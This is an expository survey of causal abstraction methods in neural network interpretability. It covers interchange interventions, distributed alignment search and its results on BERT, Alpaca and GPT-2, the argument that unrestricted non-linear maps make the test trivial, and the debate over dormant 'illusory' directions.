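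The source input is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), whose first pair doesn't match. On this input the first group has activations (0, 1, 1, 0), so $p = 2$. The interchange intervention runs the network on the base but gives the first group these four values. Now $p$ and $q$ are both 2, the score is −3.6, and the output flips to True. The algorithm also outputs True, because it takes $Y_1 = \text{False}$ from the source and keeps $Y_2 = \text{False}$ from the base, and these are equal, so $Z$ is True.

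Each of the four positions holds one of three shapes, so there are $3^4 = 81$ inputs. Any input can be the base or the source, so each intermediate variable has $81^2 = 6{,}561$ single-source interchanges. Taking $Y_1$ from one source and $Y_2$ from another adds $81^3 = 531{,}441$ more. The hand-built network matches the algorithm on all of these interchanges.

Trained networks rarely do so well, so researchers report the share of interchanges on which network and algorithm agree, the interchange intervention accuracy. For a single variable $Y$ and a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$, it is

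$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|^2} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{X}} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{X}} \mathbb{1}\left[ N_{Y \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{Y \leftarrow s}(b) \right].$$

Here $N_{Y \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ when the cell for $Y$ is set to the value it takes on source $s$, and $A_{Y \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output after the same swap. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the test only compares ordinary outputs.

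This score is an average, so it can be high even when the network fails systematically. If the network disagreed with the algorithm whenever one particular input was the base input, it would fail 81 of the 6,561 interchanges and still score 98.8%. The theory also allows stricter measures, such as the largest disagreement across all interventions, and different weights for different inputs. Geiger and colleagues suggest that some inputs may need a perfectly faithful account for safety reasons, while others matter less.

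### What the interchange test adds to a probe

A second network could solve the task with other neurons but still contain the first group of four, disconnected like the "blue" neuron. A probe would still recover $Y_1$ from that group, but an interchange on it would never change the output. Under the algorithm, the output should change in the 2,916 of 6,561 cases where $Y_1$ differs between base and source.

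The useless group would still match the algorithm in the other 3,645 cases, so its interchange intervention accuracy would be 56%. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score an irrelevant part of the network would get.

Researchers can still use probes to find candidate locations for a variable. Geiger and colleagues treat the directions that a linear probe uses as one such candidate, which researchers can then test by swapping only the part of the activation that lies along those directions.

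The test also provides more information than an ablation. Setting the first group to zero in the original network has the same effect as treating the first pair as always matching. The output becomes wrong on the 54 inputs whose first pair doesn't match, and accuracy falls from 100% to 33%. This shows that the group matters, but not what it does. The interchanges test whether the output changes in the cases where an equality variable would change it and stays the same in the others.

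On this view, a direction isn't a feature just because steering along it succeeds. Steering can act through a quantity that never varies between inputs, such as the constant 5 in the network that outputs $u + c$. Geiger and colleagues conclude that steering may show how to control a network's reasoning without explaining how the network reasons.

### Variables spread across neurons

The hand-built network keeps each variable in its own neurons. Trained networks often don't, in which case no partition of the neurons will work. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons contain the input rotated by 20 degrees:

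$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs True if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive, which happens only for the input (1, 1).

If the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and $h_1$ is the cell for $x_1$, then after the swap the algorithm has two true inputs and outputs True. In the network, $h_1$ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum minus 1.8 is −0.26, so the network outputs False and the alignment fails. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before the swap makes its coordinates exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives $h_1 = 0.60$ and $h_2 = 1.28$, so the network outputs True, as the algorithm predicts.

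The theory allows any reversible change of coordinates, whether or not it is a rotation. *Causal Abstraction* calls the new coordinates modular features if interventions on them behave like interventions on separate variables. Setting two different features must give the same result in either order, and setting one feature twice must leave only the second value. Every coordinate of every rotation meets these conditions, even one that later layers don't use. The requirement that later layers use a feature comes entirely from the alignment with an algorithm.

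In a layer with hundreds or thousands of neurons, nobody can guess the right rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it by gradient descent:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions $k$ for the variable. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout.
2. Start with some rotation matrix $R$.
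3. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the layer's activations $h_b$ and $h_s$.
4. Rotate both vectors, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back. If $R_k$ is the first $k$ rows of $R$, the new activation is
$$h^* = h_b + R_k^\top R_k (h_s - h_b).$$
5. Let the network continue from $h^*$ and compare its output with the output of the algorithm after the same swap.
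6. Adjust $R$ to reduce the disagreement, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

The formula shows that the swap changes the activation only within the $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by the rows of $R_k$. This subspace is the candidate feature. With several variables, each gets its own block of rotated coordinates, and any leftover coordinates keep their base values.

### The first experiments

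Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network trained on hierarchical equality, with random vectors in place of shapes. The network solved the task perfectly. In its first layer of 16 neurons, DAS found subspaces for both equality variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00, using eight dimensions for each. With one dimension for each, the accuracy was still 0.88. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached at most 0.60, and aligning the variables with the neurons closest to the learned subspaces gave 0.73.

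These scores may be too high, because they come from the interchanges used to train the rotation and are the best of three runs. But the same search failed for a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. Although that algorithm also solves the task perfectly, no alignment for it scored above 0.55, where chance is about 0.50. The equality variables were hard to find beyond the first layer, and by the third layer accuracy had fallen to about chance.

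As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights. In small networks, DAS could not raise accuracy above chance. Accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large random layer has so many directions that some happen to shift the output the right way.

For the second experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT further to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it in one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". Putting "not" in both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. The proposed algorithm therefore had one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers,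 DAS aligned both variables with an accuracy of 1.00, using 256 of the 768 dimensions for each.

Geiger and colleagues then learned a second rotation inside the subspace for word entailment to test whether it split into smaller parts. They found that part of the subspace could stand in for the identity of the first word, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace therefore stored the two words, such as "taxi" and "car", rather than the relation "taxi entails car", which later layers could still work out from the words. It had scored well as an entailment variable because swapping both words also swaps every fact that depends on them. In the equality network, the same check scored about 0.51, which suggests that the network had computed equality itself and not just stored the objects.

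So a perfect score shows that a subspace can stand in for a variable, but not that the network has already computed the variable at that point. The follow-up test is as important as the first for anyone who wants a feature to be a unit of the network's own computation.

### Price tags in Alpaca

These networks were small or trained for a single task. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca was prompted to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

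Boundless DAS also learns how many dimensions a variable needs. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much of its value comes from the source. Training moves the boundary between high and low weights and gradually sharpens it until every coordinate is fully inside or fully outside the subspace. Successful alignments needed only 5 to 10% of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions.

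Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task. The baselines below come from swaps under a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Variables to align | Best accuracy | Approximate baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower price? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower price? Is it below the upper price? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
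| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of prices as one interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two algorithms fit about as well as Alpaca's errors allow. The score of 0.90 can exceed the task accuracy because a swap sometimes moves the model from a state that would give a wrong answer to one that gives a correct answer. The first two algorithms are compatible, since marginalising the right-boundary variable from the second gives the first. The last two do only a little better than their baselines.

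The alignments also held up on prompts not used to train them. A subspace that Wu and colleagues found with prices of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 with prices of $2.51 and $5.51. A subspace for both boundaries scored 0.83 after they added irrelevant text to the prompt, and 0.83 again when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". These results are better evidence than the original score, because a rotation matrix with 16.8 million parameters can easily fit chance patterns. On a model of the same design with random weights, Boundless DAS reached up to 69% at some positions, about the score from always giving the most common answer. That alignment fell to 0% in the same transfer tests.

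### Newer methods and a common benchmark

Recent work keeps the basic design of DAS but tests it more strictly. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to look for number variables in networks that process sequences. It trains separate rotations for different subspace sizes, keeps the best, and measures accuracy on interchanges held out from training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any learned invertible function in place of the rotation. It also sets aside a subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour, which would include information that a probe can read but the network doesn't use.

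Until 2025, researchers mostly tested such methods on tasks they chose themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. One track scores methods that locate circuits, and the other scores methods that locate causal variables. The tasks are simple arithmetic, identifying which of two people receives an object, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. Each input comes with fixed counterfactual inputs to serve as sources.

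In the causal-variable track, a method must supply a location in the network and a featurizer, a function that turns the activations there into candidate features. The benchmark then swaps the chosen features between inputs and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the algorithm predicts. Part of the test data is private, and for the task about two people, the private part contains names that don't appear in the public data.

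The multiple-choice task shows how a good counterfactual can separate variables that usually vary together. Suppose the proposed algorithm first finds the line that contains the right colour and then reads the letter on that line. In the base, the right colour is on line four, next to the letter D. In the source, it is on line two, and the letters are W, X, Y and Z. The output should be B, the letter on the second line of the base, if the swapped features hold the line number, and X if they hold the letter. A probe trained only on questions with the letters A to D in order couldn't distinguish the two variables, because each line would always have the same letter.

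The test requires a model that can do the task. Gemma-2 2B answers all the colour questions correctly, while GPT-2 Small, a common subject of earlier interpretability research, answers only 6% correctly.

Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best at locating causal variables, and that features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. DAS did better partly because it is trained to find a specified variable, using swaps much like those in the test, while autoencoders are trained without the variable or the swaps. The comparison between autoencoders and neurons is more informative, because neither is fitted to the algorithm. If autoencoders recovered the units that a network computes with, selecting from their features should locate the variables better than selecting from raw neurons, but on these tasks it didn't. The result covers only variables that people had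 already proposed, so autoencoder features could still correspond to something else the network uses.

The benchmark later became the basis of an open competition. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entries that used non-linear functions substantially improved results in the causal-variable track. This might mean that models encode some variables along curves, which a rotation can't isolate. It might also mean that more flexible functions pass the test more easily, which becomes a serious concern when the function is unrestricted.

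### The algorithm comes first

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where". Researchers first decide what the network might be computing, then search for where it does so. This order makes the interchange test's predictions precise, but the method can't find a variable nobody has proposed. Hierarchical equality and price checking have obvious algorithms, but for most of what a language model does, such as continuing a story or judging whether a request is sincere, nobody has an algorithm to test.

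A low score is therefore hard to interpret. The algorithm may be wrong, or it may be right and the search may have covered the wrong layer, found a poor rotation or missed a non-linear encoding. Wu and colleagues say of their own method that failing to find a causal structure doesn't prove there isn't one. An algorithm that always gives the right answer also can't fully match a model that is right 85% of the time, even if the model follows the algorithm on most inputs, because the algorithm doesn't reproduce the model's errors.

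A high score is more informative, but it supports a claim about a particular algorithm on particular inputs. Wu and colleagues write that even a score of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. Several algorithms can fit the same network, so whether a subspace counts as a feature depends on which algorithm one has in mind. This will not satisfy people who expect a network to have a single list of features that doesn't depend on a hypothesized algorithm. Sparse autoencoders offer such a list, but their features did no better than neurons on MIB's tasks.

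## When the interchange test is too easy to pass

DAS uses a rotation to search for features, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible change of coordinates. Researchers have good reason to look beyond rotations, because language models seem to arrange some things along curves, such as the days of the week around a circle. But if any reversible change is allowed, almost any network can pass the interchange test for almost any algorithm.

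### Any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images qualify.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
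4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Some change of coordinates then makes the network agree with the algorithm on every interchange intervention.

The proof constructs these coordinates directly. For example, hierarchical equality has 81 possible inputs. For a layer with two neurons, we can number the inputs and give the activation for input $n$ the new coordinates $(n, n)$. The first coordinate is the cell for $Y_1$, the variable for whether the first pair matches. Since $n$ determines the value of $Y_1$, the variable can be decoded from its cell.

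Swapping the first coordinate from input 7 into a run on input 3 gives $(7, 3)$. No ordinary input has these coordinates, so we can still choose which activation they stand for. We run the algorithm with $Y_1$ taken from input 7 and everything else from input 3, note its output, and let $(7, 3)$ stand for some activation from which the network gives that output. The third assumption guarantees that there is one. Doing this for all 81 × 80 = 6,480 pairs of different inputs gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

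The change of coordinates now stores the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only a separate activation for each input and some way of producing each output.

Most of the assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly map different inputs to different activations. ReLU networks can map different inputs to the same activations, but in the small network they tested, no two of 1.28 million inputs did so. Some language models may be unable to rank certain tokens first, which would violate the third assumption, though this seems to be rare in practice.

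### Aligning networks that can't do the task

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent might not find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could by rerunning DAS with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation.

On hierarchical equality, rotations again did much worse in the third layer than in the first, while the non-linear map was close to perfect in all three. The drop therefore came from the limits of rotations, not from the equality variables fading with depth. But even in networks with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80%, compared with about 50% by chance.

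In the second task, which involves two people and an object, the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana" after a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi. The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task. The non-linear map aligned the algorithm with versions of all four models that had random weights, with about 100% accuracy. It also aligned the algorithm with the two trained models that fail at the task, though less accurately.

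The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, including before the first step, while a rotation came close to that score only at the end.

The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, because they violate its fifth assumption. But that assumption matters only when the base and source are the same input, because then the swap changes nothing. With any other pair, the swap can create a new combination of coordinates, and the map can send it to an activation that gives the right answer.

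One algorithm, the version of hierarchical equality that stores the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% with every map, although an alignment exists according to the theorem. The non-linear map fitted more than 99% of its training examples when there were only 1,000, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. The map was probably too small to store so large a table, and limited map size is not a reliable safeguard against passing the test too easily.

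### Rocks and computations

Philosophers have argued about a similar result for decades. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. For example, a rock passes through four slightly different physical states over four minutes. If the automaton goes through states A, B, A and B, we can call the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B". With these labels, the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order.

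David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labels cover only what the rock happened to do. A system implements a program only if it *would* also have moved to the right next state from states it was never in. If the program's states have several parts, each part must correspond to a separate part of the system.

The triviality returns when the map is unrestricted. Interchange interventions seem to meet both demands, since they test what would happen if a variable had another value and each variable has its own cell. But an unrestricted map doesn't keep information about other variables out of that cell. In the example above, each coordinate contains the number of the whole input, so the cell for $Y_1$ also contains everything about the other pair. The intervention appears to swap one coordinate, but it replaces the whole activation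 with an entry from a table.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites both the theorem and work on triviality arguments. A defender of causal abstraction can accept the theorem and conclude that a claim about implementation always needs a restriction on the map, but then has to say which restriction is right and why. Chalmers replied to Putnam in the same way, keeping the idea of implementation and tightening its conditions.

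### Three restrictions

The usual choice is to allow only linear maps, specifically rotations. One reason is that a network usually multiplies an activation by a matrix next, and a matrix can pick out a direction in a single step. The next layer can't directly use a quantity that only an eight-layer network can extract. But the later layers together also form a deep non-linear network, which may well decode a quantity encoded as a circle or a helix. Even with only rotations, the test can be too easy to pass, since DAS beat chance on random networks whose hidden layers were wide enough.

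Sutter and colleagues found that rotation scores followed the language model's real performance through training much more closely than non-linear scores did. They take this as an intuitive reason to favour linear maps, but admit they can't formalise it. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so rotations may also partly learn the task.

**Simple maps.** Another option is to allow nonlinear maps but limit their complexity. How powerful a probe should be is an old dispute. Researchers have tried control tasks, curves of accuracy against complexity, and penalties for the length of the probe's description, but none of these produced an agreed cut-off. Comparing networks doesn't require one, however. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, maps with only one or two layers became good enough for a perfect score, so training had made the variable easier to isolate.

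A map that works like a lookup table can't generalise, because it has no entries for new inputs. The main experiments on names used new sentences for testing but reused the names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the random network. On the trained network, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and the rotation did reasonably well.

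This restriction has the clearest justification of the three, because we want an explanation of a network to hold on inputs we haven't tried. It still doesn't exclude every bad map. The objects in hierarchical equality were random vectors, so the test inputs there were new as well, yet the map scored over 80% on random networks. A map that has itself learned to compare two vectors will generalise just as well as a network that compares them. New inputs expose a map that has memorised the answers, but not one that has learned the algorithm. (Each restriction also assumes something about the form a usable variable takes, which invites a charge of circularity.)

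### Dormant pathways

A single direction can mislead even if it was found by a rotation and tested on new inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose a layer's activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 on some inputs and 1 on others, but later layers don't use it. The second would change the output if it varied, but it is 0 on every input. Swapping either coordinate between inputs therefore leaves the output unchanged, so neither is a feature under any definition based on use, at least for these inputs.

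Now swap along the diagonal between them, the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The base is $(-1, 0)$ and the source is $(1, 0)$:

1. The base extends −0.71 along $v$, and the source extends 0.71.
2. The swap has to add the difference, 1.41, along $v$. This adds $1.41 \times (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1)$ to the base.
3. The new activation is $(0, 1)$.

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, so the output changes. This change comes entirely from the constant coordinate, even though the difference between the inputs came entirely from the ignored one. Makelov and colleagues call the ignored direction disconnected and the constant one dormant.

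In an interchange test, swaps along different directions can change the output exactly as an algorithm predicts. One toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The third neuron appears to carry the number. Swapping its value from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Swapping along the diagonal of the first two neurons instead gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, even though the first neuron doesn't affect the output and the second is always 0 in normal runs. Both directions score 100% for every pair of inputs.

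### A dormant direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small on the task about two people. Earlier work on the model had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the repeated name's position to the residual stream, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read it and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

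This MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so its output matrix maps at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer to zero, which leaves plenty of room for disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the hidden layer and another in the residual stream, then swapped the activations along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the right name's logit lead over the wrong one, where 100% means the lead is gone on average.

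| What they swapped | Reduction in the right name's lead (%) | Answers that changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

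The direction in the MLP removes nearly half of the lead, but replacing the whole hidden layer, which contains that direction, removes none of it. Most of the effect also disappears without the part that the output matrix ignores. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. (No direction in the stream is invisible to every later part, so "ignored" there means ignored by the three main heads that copy names.)

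Testing on new inputs worked against lookup tables, but it doesn't help here because these results already come from names, objects, places and sentence templates that were not in DAS's training data. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

Makelov and colleagues also found dormant directions for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. A swap could make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the ignored part of the direction. This may explain the earlier puzzle of why fact editing works even in layers that don't appear to store the fact. Fact editing makes a small change to one layer's weights to alter what a model says about, for instance, a landmark's location. They show that such an edit is nearly equivalent to intervening on a single direction, so it could work by activating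 a dormant pathway.

### Whether it is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these directions an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the term "illusion".

Their main objection is that the check for illusions also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the third neuron is supposed to be a good direction. Its vector, $(0, 0, 1)$, is the sum of a part that the output weights ignore, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping from 5 into 1 using the remainder alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Most of the effect is gone, so the check classifies the neuron as an illusion.

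The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, which makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this example it removes the problem. The check still doesn't work, because the diagonal of the first two neurons also gives 5 after rescaling. With a single output, every direction that affects the output has the same remainder apart from its length, so the check can't distinguish genuine directions from dormant ones.

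Wu and colleagues also argue, more generally, that a direction the network really uses will usually have a part that later layers ignore. Earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary, later weights determine which directions are ignored, and these two sets of directions need not be perpendicular. This seems right, and it means that an ignored part alone can't prove an illusion.

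They are also unimpressed by the experiment on names. Swapping along the direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of the answers, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. Scores in their own study of Alpaca were around 85%, so they regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues think the reduction in the lead is a better measure, because several parts of the network may contribute to the same signal. If one part removes half of the lead, three such parts would change the answer. The objection about low scores is weaker for the experiments on facts, where swaps did change the answers.

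The underlying disagreement is about what a successful swap should show. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-documented dormant direction as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues want the swap's effect to follow the route the network takes on ordinary inputs.

In the toy network, it isn't even clear which route that is. We can describe its hidden layer with three new perpendicular axes, along $(1, 1, 0)$, $(1, -1, 2)$ and $(-1, 1, 1)$. On every input, the whole signal then passes along the first axis, the supposedly dormant diagonal. The second axis varies but has no effect on the output, and the third could affect the output but never varies. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the axes can make a supposedly illusory direction carry the signal, and that calling a direction illusory assumes that the model's parts are meaningful boundaries.

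They reply that in real transformers, attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, so an explanation that mixes them would be more complicated. Any MLP that lies between a part that writes a signal and a part that reads it will probably contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all these MLPs took part in the computation. The result with random weights supports them. If a direction like this exists whatever an MLP's weights are, finding one gives no evidence of what the MLP has learned. The direction may be useful for controlling the model, but it is a poor candidate for a unit of the model's own processing.

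### Activations the network never produces

After the swap in the toy network, the hidden layer contained $(3, 2, 1)$, whereas on ordinary inputs its activations always have the form $(a, 0, a)$. Many interventions create activations that ordinary inputs never produce, and these can differ from ordinary activations along directions that aren't dormant. Suppose a layer's activations all lie on a circle of radius 1, and we replace the first coordinate of $(0, 1)$ with that of $(1, 0)$. The result, $(1, 1)$, lies outside the circle. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1.5)$ outputs 0 everywhere on the circle, because $x + y$ never exceeds 1.42 there. At $(1, 1)$ it outputs 0.5, and any downstream effects of that output never occur on ordinary inputs.

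*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* compared activations before and after a wide range of interventions and found that the altered ones often fall outside the network's natural range. The paper distinguishes harmless divergence from a pernicious kind. In one of its synthetic examples, an unnatural activation switches on a hidden pathway, and the network still behaves as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. In another, the intervention causes a change in behaviour that stays dormant, so the test does not detect it.

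Biologists have a comparable problem when they study brains. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupted the bird's song at once, while permanent damage to the same region caused only temporary difficulties. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so its effect on the song didn't isolate the region's own role.

Measuring how far an altered activation lies from the natural ones, and distrusting swaps that go too far, isn't a sufficient precaution. In the toy network, swapping the third neuron looks legitimate, but it gives $(1, 0, 5)$, which lies 2.83 from the nearest point on the line of natural activations. Swapping along the dormant direction gives $(3, 2, 1)$, which lies only 2.45 away.

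The relevant criterion is whether later layers treat the altered activation as they would a natural one, which is hard to establish. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that the earlier paper left open "a principled method for classifying harmful divergence". Such a method is hard to validate because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

Requiring activations to look natural wouldn't block unrestricted maps either. The proof by Sutter and colleagues maps each new combination of coordinates to an activation the network never produces. But that activation could be extremely close to the activation of an ordinary input that already gets the desired answer. Every altered activation would then look natural, and the score would still be 100%, because a small enough change to an activation doesn't alter a clear-cut answer.

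In practice, examining what happens between the swap and the output gives more convincing evidence. Makelov and colleagues did this for their direction in GPT-2's residual stream. The heads that earlier work had identified as the source of the position signal write to this direction. It also closely resembles the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, which the researchers had computed separately, using those heads' attention scores. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

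## How the answer depends on the hypothesis, the inputs and the measure

The evidence for that direction in GPT-2 Small is unusually good, but it depends on the researchers' choice of algorithm, sentences, replacement and score. With different choices, they might have found a different feature in the same network, or none.

### The proposed algorithm

Several of the algorithms that researchers propose may each fit part of the time. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes. A layer partway through the network might still hold the three numbers separately, or it might hold the sum of two of them and the third number. Pîslar and colleagues wrote a small algorithm for each possibility and used DAS to look for its variable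 in a 256-dimensional subspace at each of the 12 layers.

The algorithms with separate numbers fitted well up to layer 4. By layer 11, only the complete sum fitted. Between these layers, every partial sum fitted some of the time. $X + Y$ fitted better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use $X$ but not $Z$ when it processes $Y$. The algorithm with the complete sum scored 100% at every layer, even before the network had added anything, because a subspace that carries all three numbers can be used in place of their sum. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it does not explain the intermediate steps.

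A partial score is hard to read. If 70% of interchanges succeed, the algorithm might be roughly right everywhere, or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on the rest. Pîslar and colleagues pursued the second possibility:

1. For every pair of inputs, they recorded whether the interchanges worked under each algorithm.
2. They searched for the largest set of inputs within which some algorithm reached a chosen accuracy, and assigned that set to it.
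3. They repeated this with the remaining inputs and algorithms, and left whatever remained to the trivial model.

The share of inputs that receive a non-trivial algorithm is the explanation's strength. Demanding more accuracy usually costs strength.

They also trained the model to evaluate 64 logical expressions such as "not (not $X$ and $Y$)". A network could work out the bracket first, or it could move the outer "not" inwards and evaluate "$X$ or not $Y$". At layer 10, with a required accuracy of 100%, no single variable covered more than about half of the inputs. One combination of variables covered 75%, and another, which included a variable that only the second algorithm has, covered 88%. When the required accuracy was 80%, each variable covered all the inputs on its own. Whether the network seems to follow one algorithm or several therefore depends on the required accuracy.

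Part of the gain from combining algorithms is built in, because a second algorithm can only add inputs to those the first one covers. The procedure also chooses the sets based on which interchanges succeeded, and it counts only interchanges between inputs in the same set. The case for several algorithms would be stronger if a simple rule, such as "when $X$ is small", predicted which one the network uses.

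Several explanations can also fit the very same inputs. Take a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5),$$

and outputs $3h_1 - 4h_2$, where anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
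| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One algorithm for XOR is "OR but not AND", so we might ask which neuron is OR and which is AND. If we set the threshold for $h_1$ between 0 and 1, it is OR, and if we set it between 1 and 2, it is AND. The same is true of $h_2$, so both assignments fit all four inputs. Here an interchange rules out the assignment in which $h_1$ is AND. Running (0, 0) with $h_1$ taken from (1, 1) gives $3 \times 2 - 0 = 6$, which counts as 1. The algorithm also gives 1 if $h_1$ is OR, but it gives 0 if $h_1$ is AND.

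Interchange tests don't always single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports an exhaustive search for explanations of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained on XOR. The search found 85 circuits that each computed XOR without the rest of the network, and on average 535.8 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates. The paper then applies interchange tests to just two algorithms. Both passed with perfect accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

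Increasing the neurons per hidden layer from two to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect interchange alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such alignment. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

The researchers set a strict standard, because they treat the same algorithm in two locations as two rival explanations, when the network might hold a variable in both places. Redundant storage doesn't explain why two different algorithms can both score 100%, though. It is unclear how far the problem applies to language models, because nobody can run the full enumeration on one. The researchers found, however, 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

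### The inputs

A subspace can behave exactly as an algorithm predicts on one set of prompts and differently on others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to detect this. It covers five kinds of entity, such as cities, each with several attributes. Suppose a researcher has found a candidate feature for a city's continent. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and sets the feature to the value it takes on "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change to "Asia". The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

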